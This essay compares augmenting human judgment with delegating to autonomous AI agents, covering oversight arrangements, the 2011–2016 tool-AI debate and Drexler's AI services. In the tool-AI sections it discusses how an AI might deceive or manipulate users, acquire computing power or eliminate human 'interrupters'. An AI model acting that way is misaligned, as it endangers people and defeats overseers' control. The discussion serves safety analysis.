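# Augmenting Human Judgment or Delegating to Autonomous AI: Two Rival Safety Strategies

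## Augmentation and delegation as ways to keep people in charge

Augmentation and delegation are two strategies for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe to use. Under augmentation, AI informs or extends a person's thinking, and the person makes the decision. Under delegation, people give an AI system a task, and the system makes decisions and carries them out without a person approving each step. Supporters of both strategies generally want people to stay in charge. They disagree about whether that means people should keep making the decisions or can hand many of them to systems they have good reason to trust and some way to check.

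Both strategies rely on *oversight*, meaning people's ability to understand, veto, correct and reverse what an AI system does, but at different times. A doctor who reads a computer's advice exercises oversight before it affects the patient, while a manager who reviews an automated system's log does so after the system has acted, when some of the results may be irreversible.

Writers differ over what delegation transfers. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how AI systems fail the people who delegate work to them, defines it as transferring the authority to execute a task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds responsibility and accountability, along with clear roles and some mechanism for establishing trust. The narrower definition probably fits current practice better, since a hospital that let software book its beds would ordinarily remain accountable for its patients.

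### Basic terms

Most of the systems now in dispute start from a language model, which developers first train to predict text. A model with only this training is called a *base model*. Given the opening of a document, it produces a plausible continuation, but it hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. Developers usually then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. Models learn to carry out long tasks this way, but they also learn whatever the scoring procedure rewards, which may differ from what its designers intended.

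That gap is one source of the problem of *alignment*, making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its designers or users intend. Alignment matters most for an *agent*, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines an agent more practically as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A misaligned agent can do damage before anyone checks what it has done, while a misaligned adviser can do damage only through a person who believes it.

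The people involved are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and to *deskilling*, the loss of their own ability through reliance on a machine. Each makes the other worse. For example, a doctor who has stopped making a judgment unaided is less able to notice when the software gets it wrong.

### One hospital admission, arranged four ways

When a patient arrives in an emergency department with abdominal pain, someone must decide whether to admit her or send her home. Researchers have already studied how AI might help with this decision. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared triage nurses' predictions of who would need admission with a machine-learning model's at six hospitals in one large system, and tested whether adding the nurse's prediction improved the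 model's forecast. *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department* used past records from St. Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands to examine whether clinical decision support, software that advises a clinician about a particular patient, could shorten the time to an admission decision. The software did not admit anyone in either study. A hospital could give such a model more or less authority, and the simplest way to distinguish these options is to ask what happens if the doctor is called away.

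In the most cautious arrangement, the AI only advises. It might show a doctor an estimated 70 per cent chance that a patient will need a bed. The doctor weighs this against her own examination and writes the order herself. If she is called away, no order is written.

The hospital could instead have the AI propose and a person approve. The software drafts the whole admission order, including the ward and the reasons, and the order takes effect when the doctor signs. If she is called away, the draft sits in the queue and the patient waits.

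In a third arrangement, the AI acts and a person can intervene. The software places the order and books the bed, and the doctor has perhaps fifteen minutes to cancel. If she is called away during that time, the patient goes to the ward.

Finally, the AI may act first and have its decisions audited later. The software admits and discharges patients through the night, whether or not the doctor is there, and a committee reviews a sample of the cases each week. The committee can change the threshold for admission or suspend the software, but these changes affect only future patients.

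These arrangements range gradually from augmentation to delegation, except for one sharp break between approving and intervening. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe the approving doctor as a gate, without whom the process cannot finish, and the intervening doctor as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without her. They point out that an influential older scale of automation treats this break as just another step. At level 5 of that scale, the computer carries out a suggestion only if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object and then goes ahead, so a doctor's silence, which would have blocked the suggestion at level 5, now counts as approval.

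People can also control software in advance by limiting what it may do. A hospital might rule that its software may never send home a patient with chest pain. Baum and Laux expect this kind of control to still work for agents that act too fast for anyone to watch. They compare it to adjusting the sensitivity of a car's emergency braking beforehand, since the driver cannot intervene during the braking itself.

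The hospital could run all four arrangements with the same model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They illustrate five levels of autonomy with the same agent, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic effects of generative AI. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent helps when asked. At the highest, the user can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

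The choice between augmentation and delegation can also vary by action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fitting human intervention to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A hospital could reasonably let software admit patients on its own but require a doctor's signature to discharge them, because a wrong discharge can kill a patient, while an unnecessary admission takes up a bed and gives the patient an unpleasant night.

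### Three things that "preserving oversight" can mean

A hospital that claims to have preserved oversight may mean that a person holds a formal veto, that a person understands what the software is doing with a case and why, or that the staff could take the task back and do it themselves. As the software gains authority, the hospital becomes more likely to have one of these without the others.

| Arrangement | Formal veto | Real understanding | Ability to take the task back |
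|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | Complete, since only the doctor can order anything | Likely, because she examines the patient anyway, though the estimate may sway her | Strong while doctors make the decision daily |
| The AI proposes, a person approves | Complete on paper, for every patient | Depends on whether she studies the case or merely signs | Weakens as reviewing replaces deciding |
| The AI acts, a person can intervene | Lasts as long as the time window, if someone is watching | Thin for most individual patients | Requires staff who are alert and still in practice |
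| The AI acts, an audit follows | None for the patient concerned, though the hospital can stop the system | Possible for patterns across many patients, poor for any one | Rests on staff and skills the hospital has deliberately kept |

The veto is the easiest of these to write into a procedure, but it guarantees the least because it gives the overseer only the power to change the outcome. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists that power as one of four conditions for an effective overseer, who must also know when and how to use it, have control over their own conduct, and intend to reduce the risk.

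Apparent and actual human control differ most when a person's role is to approve what an AI proposes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop attending to what they approve. A doctor who signs every draft without reading it has in effect delegated the decision to the AI. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared overseer who can only intervene may protect patients better than an approver who rubber-stamps. They would not count the rubber-stamping doctor as exercising oversight.

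Lawmakers have paid less attention to people's ability to take the task back. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The article covers veto and understanding in some detail but contains no general requirement that anyone still be able to do the work without the machine.

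Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, rank three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, from least to most demanding. A person can take over when the AI fails, detect its errors, or reach *synergy* with it, where the human-AI team does better than either alone. Takeover is the least demanding only if the person still knows the situation and the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this difficulty in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that the irony now applies to AI agents. They describe some of their evidence on agents as early or emerging, but decades of research on automation support the mechanism itself.

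Auditing has strengths that a bedside veto lacks. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight of a system's record over days or weeks. Only systemic oversight is likely to reveal that a model has slowly grown less accurate, or that it treats one group of patients worse than another, because no single case shows either fault. Auditing also changes where people make the decisive judgment. In *Losing the Loop*, a paper on military command, Annett and Giordano (2026) observe that as autonomy rises, judgment shifts from the moment of action to design and policy. In the hospital, whoever sets the software's threshold has in effect decided thousands of admissions in advance.

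### Movement along the scale

People move between augmentation and delegation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval of every action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that newer users let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, though not every interruption is an act of oversight. In 17 per cent of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help.

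The two strategies mix even within one session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A Claude model sorted the decisions, so the percentages are rough. Delegating is also less risky in programming than in an emergency department, because tests catch many programming mistakes and programmers can reverse most changes.

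### Licklider, Engelbart and the partnership as a phase

Augmentation began as a way to help people think better. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist working in computing, recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then compared them in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the result suggested a division of labour. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed that people should set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely situations, while computers tested models, plotted data and did the routine work between decisions.

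Licklider did not expect this to last. He wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and that the partnership was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems. Machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what people then thought only brains could do. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do significant military thinking by 1980. Licklider concluded that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

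He also described some large automated systems in which people remained mainly to perform the functions that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not regard this as partnership. A doctor who spends the night signing a computer's drafts is in a similar position.

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, gave augmentation its name and a fuller theory. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he defined it as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as well as they need to, and find solutions. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The architect chooses the form of a building, and the clerk redraws and checks it. If the clerk warns that a window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what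 to do about it.

Engelbart listed four means of augmentation: artifacts, language, methodology and training. He accepted the phrase "intelligence amplification", which he credited to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, as long as it meant the intelligence of the trained person and the tools together. Because training is part of that system, a design that lets the person's skill decay weakens the system it was meant to improve.

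Both men recommended the partnership because they thought it would be effective. The argument that it would also be safer came later, notably with the idea of *tool AI*. According to the online forum LessWrong, this was Holden Karnofsky's term for AI that people use as a tool and that does not act on its own goals.

### The two questions in dispute

A person in the process may make outcomes safer by catching errors or by knowing things about the patient that the software lacks, as supporters of augmentation assume. But Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that overseers also miss wrong outputs and add errors and biases of their own. Feng and colleagues allow that when the material is too complex for the user to follow, involving the user may introduce mistakes that the agent alone would have avoided. Whether human involvement improves safety may well differ from task to task, and it can change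 as the software improves.

If autonomy is a design choice, a hospital can keep its doctors in charge of decisions however capable the software becomes, but it makes that choice under competitive pressure. Requiring a doctor to sign every order takes time for every patient, whereas a weekly audit takes a committee one afternoon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats approving each action as impossible once agents carry out long enough chains of actions, and proposes relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. A hospital, company or army could also relax them without that evidence because a rival has already done so.

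## Tool AI and the argument that tools become agents, 2011–2016

The safety case for augmentation took shape in a dispute about a charity. In May 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied how to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) friendly to people. AGI means AI that would match or exceed people at every kind of intellectual work. Karnofsky put his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute and thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an AGI disaster killing everyone. They published an edited transcript of their call, along with six weeks of emails, as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

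### Karnofsky's proposal

Karnofsky started from the idea that a computer able to predict the effects of different actions could report its predictions without acting on them. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes to a user's destination by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings. "Google Maps doesn't drive your car," he wrote, unless you connect it to the car, which he thought was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

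Karnofsky sketched the AGI version as a short program. It would work out what the user wanted, use a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of each action on a list, score the outcomes and select the action with the highest score. Its last step was to report that action. He believed that only the prediction step had to exceed what people and computers could already do.

A year later, in a long critique of the institute, he reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to one instruction. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012) reproduces the passage. Both kinds of system first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given the existing data D. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely effects of A along the way and other actions that would score well. Programmers can make a system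 a tool if they can separate the calculation from the step that follows it, and Karnofsky thought this separation was possible in most or all modern software.

Such a tool might misread a question and rank a poor option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception, because neither of its steps is an instruction to bring P about. He contrasted the tool, which would have no goals of its own, with an *oracle*, an AI system limited to answering questions. The institute's writers tended to picture an oracle as an agent that people had to confine because it had its own goals.

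He concluded that tool AI "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since almost all software already worked that way or could. He also thought that a tool this capable could take over much of the institute's research, because people could use it to inspect its predictions and test a goal before giving it to an agent.

In the 2011 emails, Karnofsky called tool AI "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. His proposal addressed the danger of a machine pursuing the wrong goal, but not the danger of a person using the tool to pursue one.

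Tallinn replied that a tool would not stay a tool for long. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried the tool for the best action and carried out the answer. In his example, the query is which packets of data to send over the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this conversion would "probably though not definitely" be easy. Tallinn also predicted that groups with competing systems would try to cut the time each system spent waiting for a person. Karnofsky accepted that too but thought it hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner of such a system would probably have won already.

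By the end, Tallinn and Karnofsky were disagreeing about probabilities. Tallinn summarised Karnofsky as nearly certain that the first AGI would be a tool, that its calculations would have no side effects, and that nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Karnofsky said this was close enough to his position, though not exact. Tallinn gave all three together less than a 10 per cent chance, and probably less than 1 per cent, partly because every condition had to hold. Even if each had an independent 80 per cent chance, all three would hold only about half the time.

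### Whether a person can judge the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered the 2012 critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He objected that "show people plans" is an English phrase that nobody had turned into a program. He said four parts of Karnofsky's design still needed an explanation: how the system understands what the user wants, models the world, finds a plan without checking every possibility, and explains the plan.

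Finding a plan is harder than the Google Maps example suggests. Even a route planner uses heuristics to avoid examining every route, so its answer depends on those heuristics as well as on the goal. Yudkowsky gave the Rubik's Cube as a harder case. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, but people needed about 30 years of mathematics and computing to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves. To improve on such work, a tool would have to do original research and write its own programs, not just score a list of options.

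The explanation may also be useless to the person who receives it. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, you may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Designers could require plans to be understandable, but Yudkowsky expected any such rule to cause new failures. He borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

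Karnofsky answered in the comments that people could handle such failures by experimenting. A program would display its plan and answer questions about it, using fixed procedures that had no goal of their own. People would adjust the program until its plans looked safe, carry out those plans by other means, and automate more only after the program had proved reliable. He applied this method to AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of AGI. Yudkowsky replied that the method failed at the first step. AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, and its users would not know what its internal models referred to, so they could not give it a goal in the outside world.

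Karnofsky's method suits mistakes that people can see and survive, including most mistakes in a hospital or an office, but the institute worried about a plan that looks safe on every inspection and then fails once, irreversibly. Yudkowsky conceded that he had not made much progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

Stuart Armstrong, another of Karnofsky's critics, thought that nearly the whole problem lay in the instruction to summarise. In *Tools versus agents* (2012) he argued that a real plan would consist of steps like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician", which would not make clear where the plan led, so the user would have to judge it by its summary. People could train a system to summarise toy problems well, but that would not guarantee a good summary of a plan affecting everyone's future. Armstrong also expected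 a tool's plans to favour having the user return to it for more advice, since any plan can use a capable AI as a resource. He also worried that a tool might select advice because people would accept it, a concern that became more prominent in later work on AI services. He still rated a tool slightly safer than a free agent.

One commenter objected that Armstrong had assumed an opaque AI, whereas people understand how a spam filter works and can adjust it. The objection was fair in 2012, but it applies poorly to neural networks, whose developers can explain how they trained a network but not why it gave a particular answer.

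Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), proposed a way to remove a tool's incentive to deceive. In *Superintelligence 16* she distinguished a tool that searches for a plan that would work if someone followed it from a tool that searches for words that would bring about the result. The first kind ranks an effective plan above a more persuasive but weaker one, even if the effective plan sounds too bad for anyone to adopt, so disguising a plan would not raise its rank. Grace acknowledged that a user might still fail to notice something perverse in the instructions.

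She took up the remaining problem, ignorance, in *Superintelligence 15*. Suppose an AI sincerely tries to do what people want and describes the outcome before it acts. Any description of a large plan must leave out almost everything, and an AI that misunderstands its user's values will not know which omitted detail matters. A preview helps most when the AI knows that some feature might bother the user but is unsure whether it will. Hospital software might flag a 3 a.m. transfer because patients often complain about being moved at night. If it has no record that a patient lives alone and cannot climb stairs, it will not flag her discharge. The doctor may catch the problem, but only from having talked to the patient, because the displayed plan would not reveal it.

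### Danger inside the search

Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by what they do with their conclusions. In Grace's summary, an oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range aims. Bostrom noted that people could use any of these to imitate the others, so the types differ more in how people try to control them than in what they can ultimately do.

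Bostrom objected that a tool AI could do harm before it gave anyone a plan to approve. As AI improves, a programmer can state what counts as success and leave the software to find a solution. A sophisticated search will also plan how to search, including what data to gather and how to use the available computers. Bostrom feared that this plan might include acquiring more computing power, or "the elimination of potential interrupters (such as human beings)", and that the software would carry it out while still working on its answer. The essayist Gwern quotes the passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) and shares the worry.

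Tallinn had raised the same worry in 2011, and Karnofsky had replied that computers evaluate complicated formulas every day without interfering in the world. Karnofsky was right about a program that can only calculate, because it may work out that more computers would help but has no way to get them. His reply does not cover a system that can run code or search the internet while working out an answer. A check at the end of that process leaves the earlier actions unsupervised.

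Bostrom concluded that if powerful tools are likely to behave like agents anyway, developers should build an agent openly, so they can more easily see which criteria determine its output. This seems only half persuasive, because although developers can inspect a stated goal more easily than a hidden one, they can still state the wrong goal, and an agent can act on it without any further step. Grace also questioned whether every powerful tool must work by search. If a user already has a plan and a system describes its main consequences, the system selects its words for accuracy rather than for their effect on the world.

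### The economic argument and Amdahl's law

Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally advises people. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, and factory robots carry out movements themselves instead of recommending them to a worker. People notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overlook the rest. Yudkowsky thought designers keep a person involved when the benefits of human advice outweigh the drawbacks, and that the drawbacks are usually greater.

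Gwern turned this into a prediction that agents would displace tools. Part of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, the total can never exceed 1 / (1 − p).

A task might take 100 minutes, of which 90 are work that software could take over and 10 are human review. If the software does its part ten times faster, the task takes 9 + 10 = 19 minutes, which is a little over five times faster. If the software becomes instantaneous, the task still takes 10 minutes, so automating everything except the review gives at most a tenfold speed-up. If a person reviews only one case in ten, review averages one minute per case and the limit rises to a hundredfold.

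| Time the software needs per case | Every case reviewed | One case in ten reviewed | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 91 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 9 minutes | 19 minutes | 10 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Almost none | 10 minutes | 1 minute | Almost none |

The table gives average times. An organisation with slow software has little reason to drop the review, since doing so would save only a tenth of the time (first row). When the software takes one minute, dropping the review makes the process eleven times faster. The reviewer is as fast and useful as before, but her review now takes up most of the total time because the software has sped up. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a person who accounts for half the delay in each decision prevents the system from ever running more than twice as fast.

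An organisation can partly escape the limit by hiring. Ten reviewers can handle ten cases at once, for ten times the wages. This helps with hospital admissions, where one patient's case seldom depends on another's, but not with a chain of decisions in which each must wait for the last, as in trading or a long programming task. Gwern's argument is most convincing for such chains.

Amdahl's law also measures only time, not errors. Suppose the software makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches every error she sees. If she reviews all the cases, no errors get through. If she reviews a random tenth, she catches one on average and misses nine. If the software can direct her to the riskiest tenth, and that tenth contains eight of the errors, she misses two. Whether the faster arrangement is worthwhile therefore depends on how well someone can choose which cases to review. Grace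 added that even when the costs of oversight are small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, they may still make supervised systems uncompetitive, especially when the oversight exists mainly to prevent very unlikely disasters. Such oversight looks wasteful because reviewers almost never find anything wrong.

Gwern also argued that people who ask for directions usually want to reach their destination and would happily skip the driving. He therefore expected buyers to accept an agent that was worse than a person in many ways if it was much cheaper or faster. Bostrom had made a related argument that a modern economy has too many tasks, which change too quickly, for anyone to write special-purpose software for each, so he saw a great advantage in software that could learn new tasks by itself.

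Gwern was less convincing on safety. He noted that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and said it was unclear whether a human pilot makes flights safer on balance. But accident records include the crashes pilots caused and not the ones they prevented, so they are not enough to answer the question. He acknowledged that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some fields. Rivalry between companies and between armies would encourage adoption.

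### Advanced chess

Gwern's best illustration is advanced chess, in which teams of one person and a chess program play each other. In his account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for tactical blunders. From the late 1990s into the early 2000s, players began to leave most of the play to the programs. People still contributed a good deal by choosing among the moves that several programs suggested. Knowing when to trust which program had become a separate skill, and successful players no longer had to be grandmasters.

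The programs then improved further. Around 2007, by Gwern's estimate, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including slips of the mouse. People limited themselves to preparing the programs' opening moves before the game. In terms of the hospital arrangements, the player had gone from a doctor who takes advice, to a doctor who approves proposals, to a committee that sets the rules in advance and takes no part in treatment.

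Karnofsky had told Tallinn that in any given field he expected a team of people and computers to surpass human ability before a computer did so alone. Chess suggests that such teams can be valuable but only for a time, much as Licklider had predicted for the human-computer partnership he proposed. Yudkowsky observed in 2012 that hybrid systems occur mainly where machines cannot yet do something that people can.

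The chess case is suggestive but narrow. Gwern gives dates and describes a trend, but doesn't give figures for how often each kind of team won. A chess program has all the information about the position that the player has, whereas a triage nurse can notice that a patient is frightened of going home, which may not be in the software's data. A chess program's mistake can also lose only a game, so the history of chess cannot show how useful a human veto is when some mistakes are fatal.

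### Why choosing actions can improve learning

Gwern's second argument was that agents would also be more intelligent than tools, an advantage beyond speed and cost. Learning involves choices about which data to study, how long to think and what to try next. A system that learns to make these choices well should outperform one that takes whatever it is given.

The benefit of choosing data is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature at which a part fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows only whether the part survived. If she always tests the midpoint of the remaining range, each result halves that range, and ten tests locate the answer to within one degree. If the temperatures are random, she will typically need a thousand tests or more. In general, for a tolerable error ε, the number of random tests grows in proportion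 to 1/ε, and the number of chosen tests in proportion to log(1/ε). Gwern cites a 2010 survey by Settles for theoretical results of this kind. The gain is usually smaller in messier problems, but it arises for the same reason, which is that most new examples repeat what a system already predicts well and a few are very informative.

The same applies to computation. A network can learn to focus on the relevant part of an image or sentence, a method called attention, or to use more steps on hard questions than on easy ones. Designers have to penalize the network for each extra step, because a network trained only to avoid errors would use as many steps as it could on every question.

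Experiments matter most when useful examples are rare. A collection of random robot-arm movements might contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection would have none to imitate. A system that can try movements and adjust to the results can learn to grip. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional strength to well beyond any person by playing against itself. Programs trained only on human games may also respond badly to strategies too poor for any competent person to play, because those games contain no examples of how to punish them.

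Gwern's argument uses "action" very broadly. It counts a network as acting when it selects which word in a sentence to attend to, even though this changes nothing outside the computer. Karnofsky's tool could use attention, vary how long it computes and choose its own training examples, and still leave every action outside the computer to a person. Most of the gains that Gwern lists come from internal actions like these, so they are compatible with tool AI.

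Only experiments on the outside world count directly against Karnofsky's tool, and it could still propose those experiments for a person to run. In the engineer's case, he would find the answer far sooner with ten approved tests than with a thousand random ones. The tool keeps nearly all of the saving in data but is slowed by waiting for people, so this part of the argument from intelligence reduces to the argument from Amdahl's law.

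Gwern also doubted that Google Maps was a pure tool. So many drivers follow its directions that the directions change the traffic, sometimes for the worse. He assumed that Google constantly tests variations on users to increase usage. That would make the map and the company that tunes it, taken together, a system that pursues a goal by influencing drivers, even though each driver can ignore the directions.

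YouTube supplied a clearer example after the essay first appeared. Its earlier recommendation system predicted the next video a viewer would watch. The replacement was trained by reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still chose every video, so a person formally approved each step, but the training had given the software an incentive to change what they would choose.

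### The superset proof

Gwern offered a short proof that the best possible agent performs at least as well as the best possible tool. An agent can choose to do nothing but communicate, in which case it behaves as a tool. The set of possible agents therefore includes every possible tool, and adding options to a set cannot lower the best performance in it.

The mathematics is correct, but it compares the best possible systems, and developers have to work with the ones that training produces. The best system in a larger set may be better but harder to find. Gwern stated as conditions that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act and operates long enough to gain more from exploring than it loses. He also acknowledged that agents can be harder to build, may need much more computation to train, and may use data less efficiently.

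Exploration can also harm people. AlphaGo could lose millions of games against itself without hurting anyone, but software that learned when to discharge patients by trying different thresholds would have to send some people home who should have stayed. A hospital should count that harm in V, which could make the tool the better system to train.

The proof also does not show that agents are safe. The same reasoning applies to harm, since the most harmful agent must be at least as harmful as the most harmful tool. Gwern opens the essay by granting that agents can do damage when they take wrong actions, and argues that people will choose them anyway.

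### How the predictions turned out

Karnofsky had changed part of his view by the time Gwern's essay appeared. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, a post for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled his guess that relevant experts had strong reasons not to worry about aligning AI. He had considered the distinction between tools and agents a strong candidate for one. He abandoned the guess after getting to know AI researchers and seeing how they received Bostrom's book. He had changed his mind about what experts knew, and the technical question remained open.

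The first widely capable AI systems looked more like Karnofsky's prediction than Gwern's. Developers trained language models to predict text and found that they could also translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. People typed a request, read the answer and decided what to do with it. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from April 2023, one contributor credited Karnofsky with "sort of foreseeing the generative AI boom". The models had acquired these abilities mostly from existing human writing, without running experiments or pursuing rewards. Gwern's argument from intelligence gave little reason to expect such general ability from passive prediction.

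Karnofsky was wrong about how such systems would work, though. He had told Tallinn that people would probably have to understand general intelligence before they could build it, and would then write the prediction algorithm themselves. He doubted that trial and error could produce it, because that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Developers instead trained very large networks on human writing and got general ability without that understanding. Much of his safety case depended on people being able to see how the system reasoned, and these networks did not provide that.

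Predicting and acting also proved harder to separate than his two instruction sets implied. A model that predicts what people write can predict what a person pursuing a goal would write next. Gwern later added to his essay that he had considered the danger of agents arising inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could play the part of an agent. Base models showed that a system could gain general ability without being trained as an agent, and that it could still behave like one.

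Language models also surprised Yudkowsky's side. Another contributor to the 2023 discussion recalled a standard illustration of the alignment problem, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. Language models generally interpret such requests with common sense. Understanding what the user wants was one of Yudkowsky's four unexplained parts, and models learned much of it from text. A system may still understand a request and do something else, and the contributor added that concerns about deception and the pursuit of power remained.

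As Gwern had expected, developers then trained models further with reinforcement learning and gave them tools for searching the internet, running code and operating other software. The models had already gained general knowledge by learning to predict, and they now learned through reward to use it over many steps. This order fits Gwern's remark in his essay that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. By April 2023, a contributor to the same discussion already thought Gwern's forecast was winning, because people were turning text generators into agents as fast as they could to make money.

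Gwern and Tallinn were right about the economics before language-model agents existed. The first such agents were close to Tallinn's master program, a simple loop that queried a model for an action, carried it out, and queried the model again. Karnofsky had expected people to let a model's output trigger actions this way only when they were very confident it was safe, but companies did it while researchers were still working out how to align and monitor the models.

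Karnofsky's separable second step still exists in the software around the model. A language model has no distinct stage at which it lists actions and scores them, but when it asks to delete a file or send a message, the surrounding program can either do so or wait for a person to approve. The same model can therefore serve as a tool or an agent, depending on how that program handles its requests. Experienced users of Claude Code drift away from manual approval, as both Karnofsky's staged plan and Gwern's economic argument predict. On Karnofsky's account, this happens because users have learned what the agent does reliably, and on Gwern's, because they are tired of the delay their own approvals cause.

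## Comprehensive AI services, 2019

Karnofsky and his critics argued about a single powerful system that either waits for a person or acts on its own. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thought AI could become just as capable without relying on such a system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) wrote that a growing collection of *AI services* could together provide general intelligence.

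An AI service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources and time. His standard example is translation, where the job ends once the text is translated. A superb translation system might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would focus that knowledge on the text. Drexler saw no reason for such a system to start planning for anything beyond the text.

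Drexler's proposal combines augmentation with delegation. People would make the largest decisions with advice from AI, and could delegate much of the rest. He expected AI services to become able to do any task that people do, including driving, running experiments and most AI research. Some would be agents that act without anyone approving each step. A hospital might delegate admissions, scans and discharge letters to separate systems, while people set its goals.

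### General ability without a general agent

Drexler first argues that if AI will eventually allow people to automate every human task, it will also automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. This can happen piece by piece, because designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips are different jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. Better components improve the research tools, which then produce better components.

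Earlier writers, beginning with the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s, imagined an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine designs ever better machines. Later accounts usually described one agent rewriting itself. Drexler instead saw agents as "products, not development tools." In his version, the research process improves, and each system it produces can be a fixed piece of software.

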